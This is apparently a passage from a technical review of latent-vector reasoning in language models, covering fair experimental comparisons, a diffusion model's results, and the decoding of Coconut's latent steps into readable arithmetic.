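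A fair test would start with one base model and give every version the same examples, the same amount of training and the same number of passes per problem. The versions would differ only in what goes back to the first layer: the full hidden state, a mixture of tokens or one sampled token. The model with sampled tokens should be allowed to learn its own shorthand, since ordinary prose uses many tokens for grammar. The researchers would also have to tune the randomness separately for each version. In Butt and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training concentrated the models' next-token probabilities on fewer tokens, so a higher sampling temperature might have recovered some of the lost variety. The test would also need problems where removing the intermediate steps lowers accuracy, which rules out ProsQA for fine-tuned models.

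Zhou and colleagues argue that training is also why methods with strong theoretical results often disappoint in practice. One example is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. The extra passes add depth without sampling, but training usually scores only the last pass, so the earlier ones get no direct guidance. Their own diffusion model keeps vectors and tokens side by side. They report that its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, is more than 35% lower than that of same-size baselines. This is one of the better results for vectors, but the model learns to produce vectors from Qwen3-Embedding, a separate pretrained model, so some of the improvement may come from that model's pretraining.

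### Reading the latent steps

Researchers can often translate the vectors into words in the models they have examined most closely, which is evidence against the idea that vectors help because they hold thoughts words can't express. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, Carmen does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model has to find her total time. When they applied the unembedding matrix to Coconut's latent steps, the top tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

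A systematic search of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each latent step found a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. The search allowed numbers from the question to fill gaps. Solutions to other problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, so the matches weren't just a result of searching long lists. Without numbers from the question, the figure for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%, because their latent steps mostly held results and not the numbers used to calculate them. Symbols such as "+" and "×" rarely appeared.

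Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to recover solutions without knowing the right one in advance. They guessed which calculation each latent step stood for, changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. If Carmen did four crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 40. With GPT-2 and Coconut, they recovered a full solution for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three checks, and for 93% when one was enough. The rate was up to 49 percentage points lower with Llama. They don't claim the models use these decoded steps to reach their answers. Swapping a decoded number inside the latent step would test this more directly.

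Other researchers train a model to do the translating. *CoLT* (2026) unpacks each latent step into text as the model works, so the finished reasoning is entirely readable. The paper warns, however, that longer steps may exceed what its latent tokens can hold. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a single model both to reason in vectors and to explain them. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces continuous vectors with a learned set of discrete codes, and its decoder sometimes writes "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls such errors inconsequential because the calculation is still right. But they show that a trained decoder can fill in details by itself, as natural language autoencoders do, so a fluent translation may include details the latent step didn't contain.

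Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, so it is less surprising that their latent steps resemble written ones. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut without gradually replacing written steps, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than a model that answered immediately. Butt and colleagues' method needs no written solutions, but it builds every soft token from the existing vocabulary. A capable model that developed its own latent format during pretraining would be a much better place to look for reasoning that words can't express, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their decoding methods might not work on such a model.
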